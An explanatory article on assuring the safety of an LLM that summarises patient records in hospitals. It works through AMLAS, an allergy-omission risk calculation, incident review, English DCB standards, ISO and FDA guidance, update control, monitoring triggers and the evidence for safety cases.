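Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for building such an argument while developers build the model. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York developed it for use in any industry. Before starting, a team analyses the hazards of the whole system, for example with HAZOP, and writes the system's safety requirements. The team then works through six stages and can return to an earlier one when a test fails.

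| Stage | What the team produces | For the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | A description of the setting, the model's role and the system requirements it affects | No patient with a recorded allergy should get penicillin because of a summary |
| 2. Model requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness | The summary states the allergy in at least 299 of 300 cases, including cases with very long records |
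| 3. Data management | Data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough to meet those limits | The records include allergies that appear only in letters or under brand names |
| 4. Model learning | A model, with a log of the main design decisions | The log explains why developers chose a certain limit on input length |
| 5. Model verification | At least one test or proof for each requirement, on data the developers have not seen | Testers count omissions in a separate set of records |
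| 6. Model deployment | Tests of the model inside the working system | The allergy reaches the doctor's screen in the hospital's own software |

The clinical requirement becomes a requirement on the model in stage 2 and on the data in stage 3. Each stage also has a template for its part of the argument, so the final safety case can connect a test result to the injury it concerns. A manufacturer that builds its summariser on another company's LLM usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. It can still choose the instructions and the test records, but it has to rely more on the tests in stages 5 and 6.

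### Two manufacturers compare their practice with AMLAS

For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) discussed the method with two manufacturers, holding three one-hour workshops with each. Manufacturer A makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms. Manufacturer B predicts which patients will need unplanned care and has its own staff coach them. Neither company built a full AMLAS safety case for the study.

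Both companies already produced much of the material AMLAS requires, but neither explicitly derived its model requirements from hazards in the wider system. They judged safety mostly by performance. Manufacturer B's targets included an area under the curve above 0.80 and no false negatives for extreme events such as death.

The area under the curve is hard to link to a hazard because it does not show how many sick patients score below the threshold for help. A target of no missed deaths refers to an outcome, but a test cannot prove that a model meets it. Even if the model flagged all 60 patients in the test data who died, it could still miss up to about 5 per cent of such patients, by the rule of three.

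Neither company had set safety requirements for its data. Both agreed that developers should not see the verification data, although Manufacturer B said additional data might be hard to obtain. It also warned that engineers could see safety as a distraction from their main work, and suggested that they log only changes to the steps that most affect performance.

Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare but needs more guidance. They also wanted to add stages for monitoring and modification, because the method ends at deployment. Two companies are a very small sample, and the programme that developed AMLAS funded the review. Three of the six authors worked for health technology companies, apparently the two in the study. The workshops are good evidence of where practice differed from the method, but they do not show that following AMLAS produces a safer model.

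NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, addresses several of these gaps. It recommends involving clinicians when a team describes the care pathway, writes the model requirements, checks the data and tests the system in practice. It also adds a data drift requirement that a model given unfamiliar data should either still make predictions or give a safety warning. For example, the summariser could warn doctors when a clinic starts sending letters in a format the model cannot read.

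The guidance warns that a high average score may hide poor results on rare conditions, and that records from the hospital where a tool will run may still be biased. Monitoring and modifying the tool are part of the deployment stage, but the manufacturer and the hospital must agree on who does what.

### Forwards from an allergic reaction

A team can derive the 299-in-300 requirement for the summariser by starting with the injury and tracing each link in the chain of causes back to the model.

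| Link | In this example |
|---|---|
| Harm | A patient has a severe allergic reaction |
| Hazardous situation | A doctor who has read only the summary is about to order amoxicillin, a type of penicillin |
| Technical failure mode | The summary omits the allergy |
| Possible failure causes | The allergy appears only in an old letter, the record is too long for the model, the instructions favour brevity, or the record describes a rash after a branded antibiotic without using the word "allergy" |
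| Independent check | The prescribing software compares the order with the allergy list |

In this invented hospital, 3,000 of the 50,000 patients admitted each year have a recorded penicillin allergy. Doctors who did not know about it would prescribe penicillin to 600 of them. Trial orders show that the prescribing software fails to stop 5 per cent of such orders. The expected number of doses that reach patients is:

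doses per year = 600 × omission rate × 0.05

The hospital and its clinicians decide to tolerate at most one such dose in ten years, or 0.1 a year. The omission rate must then be no higher than 0.1 ÷ (600 × 0.05), or 1 in 300. By the rule of three, a test would need 900 records of patients with the allergy and no omissions to support this limit. If the model omitted one allergy, the test would need about 1,420 records. A random sample would need about 15,000 patients to include 900 with the allergy, so the testers should search for records of patients who have it.

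Without the prescribing check, the model could omit no more than 1 allergy in 6,000, and the test would need 18,000 records. The independent check therefore reduces the size of the test by a factor of 20. However, it must be independent of the model's weaknesses as well as of its software. Suppose a tenth of the allergies appear only in letters, which the prescribing software can't read. Even if the model omits these no more often than the others, the expected number of doses rises to 0.29 a year:

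(540 × 1/300 × 0.05) + (60 × 1/300) = 0.09 + 0.20

That is almost three times the limit, and the 60 patients whose allergy is only in a letter account for most of it. The simplest fix is probably for staff to copy those allergies into the allergy list before the hospital introduces the summariser. The software could also display the list beside every summary, so doctors do not depend on the model to report allergies.

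The team needs limits on both omitted and invented allergies. A summariser that wrote "penicillin allergy" for every patient would pass a test for omissions alone, and doctors would give many people a less suitable antibiotic. NHS Digital recommends justifying such trade-offs for each clinical use.

Once staff have completed the allergy list, the hospital can monitor the summaries by having a program compare about 250 a month with the list. At an omission rate of 1 in 300, the program would find fewer than one omission a month on average, and four or more in about one month in a hundred, so four is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If an update raised the rate to 1 in 50, the hospital would have about a 74 per cent chance of reaching the trigger in the first month. The hospital could also run the comparison before the doctor sees each summary and add any missing allergy, which would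 make the program a further control.

### Backwards from an incident

Suppose a patient with a penicillin allergy gets amoxicillin on the ward and develops hives. Reviewers can follow the same links in reverse if the hospital has kept the model's input, output and version. Four checks distinguish the likely causes.

| Check | What the answer could reveal | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Was the allergy in the record? | If not, the model had nothing to report | How staff ask about and record allergies |
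| Did it reach the model? | If not, the software may have cut the record short or failed to send a letter | The connection between the record system and the model |
| Does the same version repeat the omission on the same input? | If so, the fault lies in the model or its instructions | The model, and a test that missed the fault |
| Did the doctor see a warning when ordering? | If not, the check was off or the allergy was missing from the list. If so, the doctor overrode it | The prescribing software, the allergy list or the number of false warnings |

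The reviewers should complete all four checks. When the allergy is on the list, the patient gets the drug only if the summary omits the allergy and the prescribing check also fails.

Reproducing the omission may take many attempts, because an LLM can make a dangerous error on one attempt and avoid it on others, as GPT-5.1 did on the emergency cases. If the summariser omits this patient's allergy 5 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 repeats will show no omission. Sixty repeats reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The reviewers also have to use the same version of the summariser as the doctor did.

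Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose an incident report that would include most of the necessary details: the product and version, the state of the input, the output and any stated uncertainty, the user's response, the action that followed, the severity of the event, and whether it had happened before.

The result then goes back into the safety case. One such dose in the first year would not refute a claim of one in ten years, because there is about a 10 per cent chance of that even if the claim is true. The chance of two or more in a year is about 1 in 200, so a second dose that year would be good reason to withdraw the claim and look for a wrong assumption.

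### Who is responsible for each link

In England, DCB0129 covers the manufacturer's part of this chain and DCB0160 covers the hospital's. Under DCB0129, manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer and maintain safety documents. The summariser's manufacturer would test for omissions, publish the limit on record length and track versions. The hospital would complete the allergy list, keep the prescribing check on and monitor the monthly count.

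A link is most likely to fail when the manufacturer and the hospital each expect the other to maintain it. If the manufacturer's safety case assumes that prescribing software will stop 95 per cent of dangerous orders, each hospital has to test whether its own software does. A hospital whose software stops only half of them would need the model's omission rate to be no more than 1 in 3,000, and the manufacturer's test on 900 records could not show that. Hospitals may need help to notice the problem. Many depend on the manufacturer's experts for safety assurance, according to Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis in *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

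The 2018 versions of both standards still apply, although NHS England acknowledges that they do not adequately address AI. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, healthcare organisations and safety specialists supported keeping the standards mandatory but wanted rules on AI, stricter requirements for riskier products, better monitoring after launch and stronger enforcement. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England plans to publish its findings and propose how to revise the standards.

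The standards are described as "mandatory", but healthcare bodies must only "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has strengthened the law to let future information standards require compliance, effective July 2025, and bind IT suppliers, effective February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the current standards.

### International and American guidance

ISO/TS 24971-2, the machine-learning guidance that ISO published in June 2026, helps manufacturers link hazards to controls. One annex has a 15-row table of hazards, the events that could follow, hazardous situations, harms and possible controls. The rows cover subjects such as data quality, overfitting, bias and excessive trust in a device. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), from the standards and certification organisation NSF (not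 the US National Science Foundation), describes the table as the most practically valuable part of the document.

Earlier tables were more general. Harrison and colleagues listed four hazards for health AI in the UK, including an incorrect clinical decision or diagnosis, with causes such as an insufficient data sample. A manufacturer could agree that this hazard applies to its product and still not know what to test.

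ISO's guidance has a similar limitation, because it rarely specifies acceptable levels or how to measure them. NSF points out that the guidance mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift but does not develop them. A manufacturer could read all 15 rows and still have to work out for itself that it needs 900 records.

NSF calls the guidance's exclusion of LLMs and generative AI "conceptually leaky" and, on a strict reading, self-contradictory, because LLMs fit the guidance's definition of a machine-learning model. The charge of contradiction seems too strong, since a document can define a large category and then exclude part of it. The exclusion causes a more serious problem in practice, because an LLM that reads letters and answers only "urgent" or "not urgent" does much the same job as a conventional classifier, for which the guidance would be suitable. The LLM's manufacturer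 has to decide how much of the guidance to follow and justify the choice.

The exclusion also has a technical rationale. According to NSF, the guidance assumes a limited range of outputs and a definable right answer, whereas two good summaries of the same record may have almost no sentences in common. Starting from hazards partly solves this problem, because testers can check whether a summary mentions a patient's penicillin allergy without defining a single correct summary.

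In the United States, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* recommends how to manage AI devices throughout their life and how to apply to market them. The FDA issued it as a draft in January 2025, and it remains a draft, marked "Not for Implementation" on each page. Completing it was a second-tier priority for the FDA in fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027. Its recommendations will not be binding even in the final version.

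The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that invited comments on risk assessment, evaluation before launch and monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory specialists, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. For now, a company that sells an LLM-based device has general rules on risk management but no settled American or ISO guidance specific to LLMs.

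### What an update invalidates

Evidence in a safety case applies to a particular version of the system in a particular setting. When either changes, somebody has to find the links between hazards and tests that depended on it. In the summariser example, the most disruptive change occurs outside the model.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer replaces the LLM | Every result from the old model | The tests for all hazards, including allergies |
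| The manufacturer shortens the summaries | The omission rate | The allergy test and tests for other omissions |
| The hospital changes its record system | Proof that allergies reach the model and the screen | An end-to-end test with invented patients |
| The hospital introduces the tool on a children's ward | The description of the setting | The hazard analysis and a test on children's records |
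| The hospital turns off the allergy warnings because doctors find them annoying | The assumption that the software stops 95 per cent of orders | The calculation, which now requires a rate of 1 in 6,000 |

An overall score cannot replace these tests. A new model might make a third fewer total errors but omit allergies more often. In the note-writing tests by Asgari and colleagues, one change to the system nearly doubled major omissions. Running the same 900 records after every update isn't enough either, because developers who see the failures will adjust the system until it passes on them. The testers need fresh records, at least for hazards that could kill a patient.

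Manufacturer A in the AMLAS workshops deploys a frozen model and monitors it. A multidisciplinary team discusses and approves any change that affects the safety of the wider system. Manufacturer B recommended asking why the model needs to change before modifying it. Freezing a model keeps the evidence about it valid for longer, but changes in the hospital can still weaken that evidence, as happened with the veterans' risk score when admissions fell.

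ISO's guidance treats retraining, continuous learning and improvements to a product's concept as separate kinds of change. According to NSF, a manufacturer's risk plan should define what triggers retraining, when to return to an earlier version, and how to label versions of the device, the model, and the training and test data. Labelling the test data matters because a pass means little if nobody knows which records the test used.

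A manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to tell the FDA about some future changes to a device and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). If the FDA regulated a summariser as a device, the plan could require every new model to pass an allergy test on fresh records. The plan could not cover a hospital's decision to turn off its warnings, so the hospital needs its own change control.

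### Control points and triggers

Sebin and Karaman Sebin turn the five stages of their pathway into control points, each with accountable people, escalation triggers and possible responses. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the summariser.

| Control point | Who is accountable | Trigger | Response | Possible trigger for the summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, data and measurement | Developer or data manager, and a clinical lead | An unexplained shift in the data, or poor representation of a group | Hold deployment, revise the data and test again | Letters from one clinic stop arriving |
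| AI behaviour | Developer and deploying organisation | Performance outside its limits, overall or for one group, or worse after an update | Restrict use or return to the earlier version | Four omitted allergies in a month |
| Human response and workflow | Workflow owner and clinical leaders | Unsafe reliance, unresolved outputs or too much extra work | Redesign the task, adjust the alerts and test again | Doctors override nearly all allergy warnings |
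| Decisions and effects on the service | Clinical, operational and quality teams | Too little capacity, longer delays or unequal access | Change the threshold or workflow, or add capacity | Pharmacists cannot answer allergy queries before the next dose is due |
| Harm | Safety team, system owner and developer | A serious or repeated event, or an unresolved warning sign | Contain the problem, report it, correct it or withdraw the tool | A patient with a recorded allergy gets penicillin |

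Hospitals would review serious events immediately and other indicators on a schedule, as well as after any major change.

Under the scheme, each hospital sets its own thresholds, which is sensible because a tolerable delay in a skin clinic could be fatal in an emergency department. But the hospital has to define "too much extra work" before it can serve as a trigger, and should do so before launch, when nobody has yet spent months defending the tool. It should also give a named person the authority to switch the tool off, because patients remain exposed if a trigger leads only to a committee meeting next month.

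### Can a safety case mislead?

People who write a safety case generally want its claim to be true. The summariser's manufacturer could choose 900 short, tidy records, find no omissions and present the result as proof. A long document with many tests can also make readers less likely to ask what is missing. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had been a paperwork exercise, undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway.

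Several precautions reduce this danger. ISO advises manufacturers to set acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results cannot influence what counts as a pass. Under AMLAS, the developers do not see the verification data. The hospital could also ask someone with no stake in the product to try to refute the claim, for example by testing the model on the longest records and the oddest descriptions of allergies. These precautions work only if the critic has enough time and access. Researchers are also still studying how to appraise the evidence in safety cases, as *Safety Cases* makes clear.

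The best evidence on how safety cases work in hospitals comes from a study that did not involve AI. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examined nine NHS hospital sites that used safety cases for clinical pathways such as prescribing, handovers and sepsis care. The study included 143 interviews and analysed 13 safety cases of 14 to 360 pages. In the 11 that gave the number of hazards, teams had identified a median of 22, including some that nobody had noticed before.

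Teams were supposed to show that they had reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. They often couldn't, because front-line staff had no power over some hazards and even hospital boards could not remove them all. Some teams instead used the assurance case to ask senior leaders for support. The work also took scarce time and expertise, and leaders had to choose between preventing a predicted injury and fixing something that had already hurt patients.

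Many teams wrote down problems they could not solve, which is evidence against the idea that safety cases always produce false reassurance. However, the documents went to hospital leaders, not to a regulator or a customer, and no sales depended on them. A manufacturer may have a stronger motive to leave out bad news. Sujan and Habli still consider safety cases a valuable addition to patient safety practice, although they describe the existing NHS requirement for health IT as narrowly technological and poorly supported.

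### Does governance reduce harm?

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that this work prevents injuries. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, a 2026 scoping review, identified 77 frameworks for governing AI in acute care. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that it found many had limited real-world use or lacked comprehensive oversight, and that it called for research on what governance achieves. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review with narrower criteria, screened 10,175 records and found 19 frameworks. It concludes that most existing frameworks fail to capture how governance works and changes in practice.

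The lack of evidence does not show that governance is useless, because serious injuries from any one tool are probably too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect a difference, as in Kenya. Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that hospitals should introduce safeguards without waiting for trial results, but treat the safeguards as proposals to test. That is reasonable for an allergy check, which costs little and could plausibly help, but less reasonable for a 360-page document that takes clinicians away from patients.

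Hospitals could therefore start with the few hazards that could kill or permanently injure someone, and keep less detailed records for the rest. The focus groups on the NHS standards supported a similar division by risk.

Researchers could also study how well hospitals detect faults, which is easier to measure than injuries. They could plant known faults in test copies of the summariser at 20 hospitals, half with safety cases that trace each major hazard to a model test and half using their ordinary checks. One copy might cut off long records, and another might ignore brand names. The researchers would record how many faults each hospital found and how long it took. If the hospitals with safety cases did no better, that would be a good reason to spend the staff time on something else.
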